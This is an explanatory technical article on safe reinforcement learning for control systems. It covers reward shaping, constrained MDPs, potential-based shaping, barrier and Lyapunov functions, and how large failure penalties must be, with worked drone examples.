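# Reward shaping and the trade-off between safety and performance in learned control

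## What a learned controller is rewarded for and what it must not do

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Instead of deriving a control law by hand, an engineer writes a reward function that scores each moment of operation, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to maximize the total score. The method suits continuous control, where a machine must repeatedly set quantities such as a velocity, a voltage or a drug dose. Its weak point is safety, because the algorithm improves only what the reward measures. A limit such as a wall or a maximum dose affects the result only if someone builds it into the reward, the training procedure or a separate device that overrides the controller. Any of these methods can reduce performance, sometimes greatly.

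A drone that must reach a point without touching a wall is a small-scale example of the problem. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained and flew such a drone at Caltech. The drone, a small quadcopter called a Crazyflie, has to hover at a target that jumps to a new place every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles move towards the drone.

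### The control loop

A hundred times a second, the drone's controller receives an observation, such as the drone's position, speed and distance to nearby obstacles. It then outputs an action, here a velocity command, which a simpler onboard controller carries out. The drone's movement changes the next observation. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Engineers call the system under control the plant.

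During training each turn of the loop also produces a reward, r. The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one flight, ten seconds long in the Caltech work), with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Mestres and colleagues set the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to 0.99. At a hundred steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value, and a reward five seconds ahead counts for less than 1%. If a bad turn leads to a collision five seconds later, the collision hardly lowers the return measured from the turn.

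Training starts from a policy that flies more or less at random, so nearly everyone starts in a simulator. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) already described this as the usual practice in 2019. Mestres and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated drones side by side. Each drone flew 24 steps, about a quarter of a second, and then the algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), made actions that had turned out better than expected more probable and the others less probable. About 4,000 such rounds took roughly 790 million steps, equivalent to three months of flight for a single drone. Behaviour appears gradually. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a simulated ground vehicle that sees only a 64-by-64-pixel camera image collided often at first. It reached its target consistently by step 4,000, and its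 arrival time settled at five seconds by step 18,000.

The reward is normally not used after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that a fixed policy needs observations to choose its actions, but does not need a reward. Often the reward could not be computed after deployment anyway, because it depends on extra laboratory sensors or on variables that exist only in the simulator. In *RoboStep* (2026), for example, the simulator supplies exact contact and safety quantities for the reward and for evaluation, while the robot arm's deployed policy has only camera features and the arm's own joint readings. Vamplew and Foale's paper concerns an exception, controllers that balance several objectives non-linearly and must keep track of how much of each they have collected so far. For an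 ordinary drone, a penalty for touching walls affects flight after deployment only through the habits the drone learned in training.

### Reward, cost and shaping

The task reward for the Caltech drone is a weighted sum. The largest term gives up to 20 points per step for being at the target and nearly still, but it fades so fast with distance that a motionless drone one metre away gets about 0.002. A second term adds half a point per step for every metre closer to the target, which guides the drone when it is far away. Small penalties discourage fast spinning and jerky commands.

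None of these terms depends on the walls. Mestres and colleagues put those into a second signal, a cost, which the training algorithm handles separately. Leaving aside some smoothing, the cost registers a violation at every step in which the drone is within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or of the arena's edge. The flight ends only on actual contact, so the cost starts counting before anything breaks. (In process control "cost" often means everything a controller minimises, energy use and tracking error included. In safe reinforcement learning it means the safety signal.)

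A designer could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the drone comes too close to a wall. The designer would then have to decide how large the penalty should be relative to the reward for progress, which is hard. With a cost, the designer sets a limit in the cost's own units, such as the number of violating steps per flight, and the algorithm determines how to weigh the cost against progress.

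People call nearly all of this work "reward shaping", but the phrase has two meanings. In the strict sense, it covers only guidance terms, which are extra rewards that help the algorithm find a behaviour that is already best for the underlying task. In the loose sense, it covers any term a designer adds by hand to steer the result. The micromobility vehicle's reward has one of each. The vehicle earns 30 points for every metre of progress towards the target, which is guidance because arriving was already the aim. It loses a point for each radian per second of change in the commanded turning rate, which adds a new preference and may well change the best route. Safety penalties are shaping only in the loose sense, because they are meant to change which behaviour is best.

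### Three ways to say "do not touch the wall"

The requirement "the drone must stay 10 centimetres from the wall" is too imprecise to check, because flights vary. Some of this variation comes from disturbances, which are influences on the plant that the controller does not choose. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) models the plant as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ), where the next state depends on the present state x, the control input u and the disturbance d. For a drone, d might be a gust, a noisy position reading or a weak battery. Because of such variation, Mestres and colleagues randomised velocity, thrust, drag and command delays in their simulator. The *safe-control-gym* benchmark (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers inject repeatable disturbances into control inputs, measurements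 and a robot's inertial properties.

Because flights vary, the requirement can take at least three forms, all listed in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). As a hypothetical example, two policies each fly 100 times, at 1,000 steps per flight. Policy A cuts a corner on every flight and spends five steps inside the margin. Policy B stays outside the margin on 95 flights but spends 100 steps, or one second, inside it on each of the other five. The cost c is 1 for each step inside the margin and 0 otherwise.

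| Requirement | In symbols | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never violated in any state | P(c = 0 at every step) = 1 | fails | fails |
| Violated on at most 5% of flights | P(c = 1 at some step) ≤ 0.05 | fails (100%) | passes (5%) |
| At most five violating steps per flight on average | E(total c) ≤ 5 | passes | passes |

A limit on average damage does not distinguish rare severe violations from frequent mild ones if the average is the same, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how widely damage can vary between episodes under such a limit. One action earns a point of reward and does a point of damage, and the other ends the episode. If every episode must stay within five points of damage, the best policy does exactly five each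 time. If only the average must be five, the policy analysed there takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each turn. A sixth of its episodes then end with no damage, and about a third exceed five points.

The right form of limit depends on how serious a violation is. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept limits on averages for things such as battery drain and wear, but want a "never" rule wherever a single violation would be catastrophic. Bloor and colleagues consider limits on averages typically insufficient for engineering systems. But if gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can satisfy a "never" rule, so the designer must either assume a largest gust or limit the probability of a violation instead.

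The three forms are connected, which matters because averages are the easiest to train on. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violating step is never greater than the expected number of violating steps. If the average is held to 0.05 violating steps per flight, at most 5% of flights can contain a violation. Mestres and colleagues limited the average after finding that training directly on one yes-or-no signal per flight tended to stall learning. This method is cautious because it can reject policies that meet the 5% rule. Policy B meets the rule but averages five violating steps per flight, a hundred times the 0.05 limit.

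Discounting weakens the connection, though, because a policy can satisfy a discounted limit and still commit violations late in a flight, when they count for almost nothing. Mestres and colleagues derive a correction factor, which is about 2,300 for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99. Multiplying five per cent by this factor gives a bound far above 100%, which rules nothing out. They say their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, so the drone's low violation rate is best read as an experimental result.

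### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal statement uses the average. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a discount factor γ and a limit d. The problem, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, is to find the policy π that

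maximises J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Many algorithms solve this problem by putting a multiplier on the cost that they adjust during training.

The other two requirements can partly be written in the same form. Costs are never negative, so setting d = 0 allows only policies that violate with probability zero. If the first violation ends the flight, each flight has at most one, so the expected count (before discounting) is the probability of failure. The choice between an average and a probability therefore matters most when a drone can enter the forbidden zone, leave it and keep flying.

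Kushwaha and colleagues report the classical result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Suppose flying through a gap beside a wall saves time but always incurs some cost. A policy that takes the gap on some flights, chosen at random, can bring the average cost exactly to the permitted limit, and it may do better than any policy that behaves the same way each time. This is sensible when the cost is wear on a motor, but it would be an odd thing to want from a drone flying near people.

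### Reading return and cost side by side

Researchers compare methods on shared simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) established the format, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it. Simulated robots drive to goals, push boxes or press buttons, and incur cost when they enter hazard zones, hit pillars or knock over vases. The software outputs reward and cost as separate values at every step, and the sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* sums each over the episode without discounting. Ji and colleagues report return as a fraction of the return from ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and they report cost as a multiple of a limit of 25 per episode.

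In 2023 results on six tasks with a speed limit, a variant of PPO with an adjustable multiplier cut constraint cost by 98% and return by 45%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the speed limit protects, and reporting both figures lets readers judge.

Combining return and cost into a single score takes that judgement away. In one of the navigation tasks, PPO has a return of 1.00 and a cost of 1.93, nearly double the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, a safety-aware method, has a return of 0.72 and a cost of 0.91, just inside the limit. If the score is the return minus 0.275 times the cost, both methods get 0.47. A slightly smaller weight ranks PPO first, despite its excess cost, and a slightly larger one ranks it second. Dividing return by cost is no better, because a robot that barely moved, earning a tenth of the normal return at a hundredth of the permitted cost, would score 10.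 When Ji and colleagues report average return divided by average cost in their comparison of code libraries, the highest value is 0.64.

Return and cost are still averages when reported separately, so Wagner and colleagues also report the share of episodes with no violation. On a harder navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 17 and their own method 18, both within the customary limit of 25. However, 79% of episodes are free of violations with TRPO-Lagrangian, compared with 68% with their method. Their method has the higher return, at 2.4 compared with 0.11.

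## Guidance rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

The Caltech drone's largest reward is nearly zero a metre from the target, so a drone that starts by flying at random would learn very little from it. Guidance terms exist for this situation. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) explains them using animal training. A dog that gets a treat only for fetching the slippers may never get one, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The trainer changes the rewards as the dog improves, but a controller's reward function usually stays fixed. With fixed rewards, a dog that got a treat for every visit to the closet might never fetch the slippers.

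### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright while riding to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and rode the other half without penalty.

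A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a smaller version of the problem. Four positions stand in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses one point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If every move between positions in the right direction earns three extra points, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. A bicycle that rides straight to the goal earns 106 points in total, but one that shuttles between positions for long enough earns more.

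Subtracting three points for every step back fixes this. The step forward then earns 2 points and the step back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as it would without the guidance.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher where the prospects are better. Each time the plant moves from state s to state s′, the learner receives its ordinary reward plus

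F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a drone starts three metres from its target, moves one metre per step and earns 10 points on arrival, which ends the flight. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the target in metres.

| Move | Task reward | Guidance F | F, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m → 2 m | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 m → 1 m | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 0.99 |
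| 1 m → 0 m | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0.81 |

The guidance adds up to 3.00, and the return rises from 8.10 to 11.10. A second drone takes five steps, flying to two metres from the target, back to three, and then to the target. Its guidance terms are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also add up to 3.00 after discounting, so its return rises from 6.56 to 9.56. The direct flight is ahead by 1.54 points both before and after shaping.

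The totals agree because the sum telescopes. Over a flight of T steps,

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T₋₁ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy has no effect on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount. The average return changes by that amount too, even with gusts and other random disturbances. Klassen points out that the gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy half a point short of the best before shaping is still half a point short afterwards.

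The same argument works for each decision along the way. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return obtainable after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

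Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, and its solution is Q* − Φ. In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the plant, any other form of added reward can make an inferior policy look best, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is harmless. A designer who knows the plant well may be able to use another form of guidance, but has to check that it does not change which policy is best.

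The micromobility vehicle's reward of 30 points per metre of progress almost meets the theorem's condition. If the vehicle also loses 30 points per metre of retreat, the term is a potential difference with Φ equal to −30 times the remaining distance, but without the factor γ. The omission adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that would be a penalty of 0.3 points per step for every metre still to go. The penalty favours getting there quickly, which is probably what the designers want, but the theorem no longer applies.

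### When the episode ends

The remaining term, γᵀΦ(s_T), causes trouble if the potential is not zero when the flight ends. Suppose the designer of the hypothetical drone prefers positive numbers and uses Φ = 100 − distance. Suppose also that a wall stands beside the starting point, three metres from the target. The drone can hit the wall at the first step, ending its flight with no task reward.

| Flight | Task return | Shaped return, final Φ left as it is | Shaped return, final Φ set to 0 |
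|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target in three steps | 8.1 | −16.0 | −88.9 |
| Hits the wall at the first step | 0 | −9.7 | −97.0 |

If the final potential is left alone, adding 100 to every potential makes crashing score higher than arriving. The drone loses ten points a step, because 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, and a crash ends the losses. A large negative potential has the opposite effect and rewards the drone for delaying the end of the episode, even when the end is the goal. Setting the final potential to zero makes the total shaping reward the same however the flight ends, which restores the original gap of 8.1 points.

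Klassen states the zero condition only for problems without discounting. With discounting, the theorem describes a process that runs forever. A drone that has finished keeps receiving F = −(1 − γ)Φ in its final state, and these small amounts eventually cancel the leftover potential. A simulator that stops at the crash leaves them out. The resulting error is largest in short flights, where it is also most dangerous because flights that end within half a second are mostly crashes. At γ = 0.99 and a hundred steps a second, the leftover potential counts for 61% of its value after half a second of flight but only 0.004% after ten seconds.

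### Where the speed comes from

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*(s), the best expected return obtainable from each state. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every worse action, so the learner gets immediate feedback on whether an action was a mistake. Training would be unnecessary if V* were already known, but a rough estimate of it can still help.

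Ng and colleagues' test problems show how to choose a potential. In a grid where each step cost a point and a move went the intended way with probability 0.8, they estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight steps away got a potential of −10. In a harder version, the learner had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide there, so they based the potential on the number of flags collected.

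Many algorithms keep a table of estimated values for actions and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose table starts at the potential makes the same corrections throughout training as one that starts without it and receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess at these values, which speeds learning if it is good and otherwise slows it until experience corrects the estimates.

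### A penalty that gets refunded

A reward term that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot stop that policy from violating a safety limit.

Suppose the second position on the hypothetical drone's direct route lies inside the forbidden margin around a wall, while a five-step detour avoids the margin. The task reward is 8.10 for the direct route and 6.56 for the detour. To discourage the direct route, the designer sets a potential of −50 inside the margin and zero elsewhere. The drone receives 0.9 × (−50) = −45 on entering the margin and +50 on leaving it, which discounting reduces to 45. The penalty and the bonus cancel, so the direct route still leads by 1.54. Making the potential a thousand times larger would not change this, because the penalty and the bonus would grow equally.

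If breaking the limit earns more task reward, only a reward term that isn't potential-based, a constraint, or some mechanism outside the reward can change which policy is best. Shaping the cost signal instead of the reward doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking of policies by cost unchanged. It also shifts the expected total cost by −Φ(s₀), so the designer has to shift the limit by the same amount to keep enforcing the original constraint.

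In practice, however, training stops well before it finds the best policy, so guidance can considerably affect the policy that results. Early on, the drone receives the charge of 45 before it has learned about the refund, so it may avoid the margin for a long time, perhaps until training ends. It may also learn to avoid everything near the margin, including the target.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) show in *Decoupling Task and Behavior* how much the path of training can affect the result. They gave simulated robot arms a reward that combined a task with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt actions. Some policies trained on the whole reward from the beginning, while others trained on the task alone until progress levelled off and then on the whole reward. The final reward function was the same for both groups, with a quarter of the weight on the penalties. The success rate was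 62.1% for the policies that trained on everything at once and 97.6% for those that learned the task first. The second group also scored higher on the full reward, 0.349 against 0.282, so the first group had got stuck at worse policies. The experiment did not use potential-based shaping, and each figure rests on three random seeds per environment, but the gap is large enough to make it hard to assume that training will find the best policy for a given reward.

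Potentials can make things worse. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested two in a 15-by-15 grid world, where the agent collects rewards on coloured squares and one move in ten may go astray. The safety rule depended on the order of events, so a small automaton tracked how close the agent was to breaking it. One potential increased the penalty for moving closer to a violation. The other was based on how many transitions the automaton needed to return to its starting state, which encouraged the agent to get it back there quickly.

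They tried both potentials on two learners. RECREG's own learner has a backup policy that takes over when a proposed action looks too risky, and the potentials shaped the cost that trains this backup. The potential based on closeness to a violation slightly destabilised its learning and led to a suboptimal result. The other learner used ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty for violations, and with the same potential it collapsed into the safest possible behaviour and collected no reward. The potential based on returning to the start helped both learners, and the fixed-penalty learner improved in both safety and task performance.

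Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the collapse to a fixed penalty being sensitive to small shifts in the cost. That seems plausible, but the comparison is not a clean test of the theorem. The theorem requires the potential to be finite everywhere, whereas the potential that helped is infinite in the states that count as violations. An infinite potential at the end of a run works like an extra penalty for violating, which may explain some of the benefit. The experiment also covers only one small grid, so it is better evidence that a potential can derail training than of how often this happens in continuous control.

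### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Distance to the target is a crude potential for a machine with momentum. A drone hovering one metre from the target is in a better state than one flying at full speed at the same distance, but both get the same potential. Control theory has functions that also account for motion.

A Lyapunov function V(s) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and some controller can make it fall at every step until the plant settles. For a drone, V might combine distance to the target with kinetic energy. Setting Φ = −V gives the guidance term F = V(s) − γV(s′), which rewards the learner for reducing V. This term is potential-based, so it doesn't change the best policy, and it can teach a drone to brake before it arrives. It doesn't teach the drone to avoid a wall unless V accounts for the wall, and even then the refund argument applies.

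A barrier function h(s) deals with the wall directly. It is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative beyond. The usual condition for discrete steps is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s), with α between 0 and 1,

which lets the plant use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step. If h is simply the distance to the forbidden zone and α is 0.1, a drone 50 centimetres away may come 5 centimetres closer in the next step, and a drone 10 centimetres away may come 1 centimetre closer. A plant that starts inside the safe region and always meets the condition never leaves it. Simple distance is rarely good enough for h, because a fast drone may have no action available that slows it in time. A valid barrier function has to include the speed.

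There are two ways to put h into a reward. One is to set Φ = h. The learner then loses reward as it approaches the wall and gets it back as it moves away, so the shortcut through the margin is as attractive as before. The other is to subtract a penalty at each step that breaks the barrier condition, for instance in proportion to the shortfall (1 − α)h(s) − h(s′). The learner never gets this reward back, so the penalty can change the best policy, depending on its size. Engineers also use the barrier condition outside the reward, as a filter on actions, which does not depend on the size of a penalty.

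### Estimating danger from experience

Barrier and Lyapunov functions normally require equations for the plant. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, a method they call RADPO, learn a warning signal from experience instead. A network estimates

V_reach(s) = E[γ_cᵗ],

where t is the number of steps until the next violation, and episodes without a further violation count as zero. With their setting of γ_c = 0.9, a certain violation counts as 1 if it is immediate, 0.35 if it is ten steps away and 0.04 if it is thirty steps away. The number mixes likelihood with timing: an even chance of an immediate violation scores about the same as a certain one six or seven steps off.

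RADPO then trains on the reward r − βλV_reach(s′), where β is fixed and λ is a multiplier that rises while episodes exceed the cost limit and falls while they are below it. This is shaping only in the loose sense. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on walking humanoid robots, distinguishes direct rewards, which give the value of a function at every step, from potential-based rewards, which give the improvement in that value. RADPO subtracts the full weighted value at every step and adds nothing back. A robot that lingers next to a hazard is therefore penalized repeatedly even if it never touches it, which changes the best policy, as Simsir and colleagues intend.

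Simsir and colleagues prove that, with their discount factors and before weighting by β and λ, the accumulated charge is between one and eleven times the discounted number of future violating steps. The proof assumes exact estimates for a fixed policy. In practice the network learns from stored experience that includes the behaviour of older policies, and they do not present its output as a guarantee of safety.

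Ablation tests changed one part of RADPO at a time to find out which parts matter, using three simulated tasks with a limit of 25 violating steps per episode. Two variants replaced the warning signal, one with the immediate cost alone and the other with an estimate of total discounted future cost. Another variant changed where the penalty was applied. RADPO's policy is a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Training steers it towards those of its sampled actions that a second network scores highly. The second network normally learns from the penalised reward, but in this variant the penalty was applied directly to the weights of the sampled actions instead.

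| Task | RADPO | Immediate cost only | Estimated future cost | Penalty on the action weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving to goals among hazards | Good return, cost close to the limit | Higher return, persistently over the limit | Lower return, more violations | Return plummets, then partly recovers |
| Simple robot circling between walls | Similar return, fewer late violations | Similar return, more violations | Similar return, more violations | Return drops and stays low |
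| HalfCheetah running under a speed limit | Lowest cost, lower peak return | Higher cost | Higher cost | Higher return, cost close to the limit |

The car results fit the idea that reachability gives an early warning. The immediate cost is zero until the car is inside a hazard, but the reachability estimate rises as the car approaches, while there is still time to turn. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, can exceed its speed limit for hundreds of steps in a row, so cumulative cost is already a strong signal. Safety also conflicts directly with the reward for running. Simsir and colleagues expect reachability to help less in such cases.

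Placing the penalty in the reward was clearly better on the two navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, the better choice depends on what the limit is for. The variant with the penalty on the action weights ran faster and stayed near the limit, so a designer who considers 25 violating steps acceptable might well prefer it.

RADPO still requires tuning the coefficient β, which is 0.05 for the car and 1.5 for HalfCheetah. On another navigation task, where a simpler robot drives to goals, too large a β overwhelmed the task reward and the policy failed to learn.

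## How large a penalty for failure must be

A penalty that the learner never gets back can change which policy is best. The simplest is a fixed penalty p for failing, such as 100 points for hitting a wall. If p is too small, the best policy still crashes whenever crashing earns enough reward. How large p must be depends on how much reward the controller gains by failing and how long after the fatal mistake the penalty arrives.

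### The viability kernel

The mistake that causes a failure usually comes before it. Suppose a drone can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is flying straight at a long wall at 3 metres per second. It needs 3²/(2 × 5) = 0.9 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed half a metre from the wall, no command can prevent the collision. At 1 metre per second it would need only 10 centimetres to stop, so the same position would be safe.

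The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can still avoid failure forever. For this drone, it contains the combinations of position and speed that leave enough room to brake. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from viability theory and points out that forbidding only the failure states is not enough, because there may be no permitted action left by the time the rule applies. Once the plant leaves the kernel, it fails within a finite time whatever the controller does.

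This definition assumes that the current state and action determine the next state. For systems with random motion, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) requires that some policy avoid failure with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a probability of at least 1 − δ over a limited number of steps. This weaker requirement suits, for example, a drone in strong gusts.

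Engineers rarely know the kernel accurately. A failure penalty is appealing partly because it needs no description of the kernel, only a signal when the plant fails.

### The penalty threshold

Massiani and colleagues compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the controller maximises return using only policies that never fail from any state in the kernel. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy, but failing incurs a penalty of p and ends the run. They prove that, for every p above some finite threshold p*, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and also optimal for the constrained problem.

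The theorem requires a deterministic plant, bounded rewards and an upper limit, T_f, on how many steps the plant can spend outside the kernel before failing. If the hypothetical drone's top speed is 3 metres per second, it can put off a collision for at most 0.6 seconds by braking, which is 60 steps at 100 steps per second.

The proof sets the best that can happen to a controller that leaves the kernel against the worst that can happen to one that stays. Let R be the highest reward per step outside the kernel. A drone that has just left collects at most R(1 + γ + … + γ^T_f) before it fails, and seen from that moment the penalty costs it at least γ^T_f × p. A drone that stays can count on V_min, the lowest return that the best safe control achieves from any state in the kernel. The step out of the kernel may also bring an immediate gain, g, which is at most the highest reward for an action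 that leads out minus the lowest reward for an action that stays in. Leaving is the worse choice everywhere if

g + γ[R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^T_f × p] < γV_min.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + g/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f.

The first term in the brackets is the reward available between leaving the kernel and failing. The second is the immediate gain, divided by γ because it comes one step earlier. The third is the return the drone gives up by leaving. Dividing by γ^T_f makes up for discounting, which shrinks a penalty that arrives T_f steps later.

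With R = 1, g = 1 and V_min = 0, the thresholds are as follows.

| Longest time to failure | p* at γ = 0.99 | p* at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 12.7 | 22.9 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 418,000 |
| 500 steps | 15,300 | 8 × 10²³ |

The braking drone, with its 60 steps, needs a penalty of about 86 points at γ = 0.99. All these penalties scale with the rewards, so a task with rewards of up to 20 points a step, like the Caltech drone's, can need a penalty twenty times as large.

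The penalties in the right-hand column grow so quickly because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its value, so it has to be enormous to matter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a related result with the same exponential factor. In its setup, a failed plant loses C points at every later step forever, and safe actions score higher than unsafe ones if C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where H is the longest time to failure and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. Losing C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 11 and 173 here, close to the single penalties in the table.

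Penalties above the threshold do no harm in theory, because a safe policy never incurs them. Raising p from 200 to two million lowers the returns of policies that fail but does not change the ranking of the safe ones. A designer who cannot calculate p* can therefore choose a deliberately high estimate. This guarantee applies only when the plant must never fail, since no fixed penalty reliably expresses a small permitted risk.

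The assumption about T_f can fail in models with smooth equations of motion. A balanced pole that has tipped just past the angle from which its motor can recover falls very slowly at first, and the closer it is to that angle, the longer it takes, so the equations put no upper limit on the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues accept this but reply that the equations are wrong there, because such models often predict unbounded times to failure that nobody observes in the real system.

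### How the task reward moves the threshold

Massiani and colleagues work out one small example exactly. A robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. It loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where the cost stops. If it drives over the near edge, it earns one point per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. (The example is in continuous time, where a time constant τ takes the place of the discount factor, with γ = e^(−1/τ).)

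With τ = 1 and a fall lasting 1 unit, the formula gives a threshold of 4.4. If the fall lasts 3 units, the threshold is 39. A short-sighted robot with τ = 0.2 needs a penalty of 59 even for the short fall, because it barely takes the landing into account. Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. At τ = 10 the threshold is back up to 5.4, because the robot now gives full weight to the reward it loses on the long drive to the far end.

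Their other example is a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They discretised it in one-second steps, set γ to 0.6 and computed the threshold for different rewards. If the only reward is one point for being at rest in the correct orbit, any positive penalty is enough, because a satellite that is bound to fail never collects the point. If the reward is one point for being near the correct altitude at any speed, the threshold rises to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to recover can still collect points as it passes through that altitude. A reward that subtracts points for speed and thruster use needs a penalty of 136, because it makes some safe states look worse than some states from which failure is unavoidable.

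Dense guidance that speeds up learning can therefore also raise the penalty needed for safety. Rewards that are positive inside the kernel and negative outside it do not have this effect. The Caltech drone receives its largest reward term only when it is both near the target and nearly still, which avoids most of the satellite's problem.

A designer can also apply the penalty earlier. If a drone is penalised when it tips past a recoverable angle instead of when it hits the ground, the time to failure might shrink from 100 steps to 10, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold in the table falls from 177 to 12.7. Massiani and colleagues recommend this whenever one unrecoverable state leads to another. But if the penalty applies too early, inside the kernel, it rules out safe manoeuvres.

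### When crashing is cheaper than flying

Many control rewards consist mostly of penalties for things such as distance from the target and energy use. If failure ends the episode, these penalties also stop accumulating.

Suppose a drone loses c points at every step and cannot do better. Flying on for ever returns −c/(1 − γ), while crashing at once returns −p. Crashing therefore pays whenever

p < c/(1 − γ),

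which is 50 points for c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. A designer might think 20 points ample, since it is forty times the cost of a step, and would get a drone that dives into the ground. The general formula gives almost the same figure, 49.5. (The half point is a matter of bookkeeping, because the formula also charges the ordinary cost on the step of failure.) Here T_f drops out, since the drone pays the same cost per step until the crash whether it means to crash or not.

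If the drone can get to a place where it stops losing points within 100 steps, it loses only 32 points on the way, so a penalty of 40 is enough to make flying there better than crashing. The same penalty may be too small during training, because a drone that hasn't yet learned to reach the target keeps losing points for as long as it flies, and may learn to crash first.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with four states. Every move loses a point, the unsafe state is one move from the start and the goal is two moves away. If entering the unsafe state also loses only one point, the best policy goes straight there, because reaching the goal loses two. With a penalty above two points for entering the unsafe state, the best policy goes to the goal instead. If the last move to the goal sometimes fails and has to be repeated, the safe route loses more points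 on average, so the penalty must be larger.

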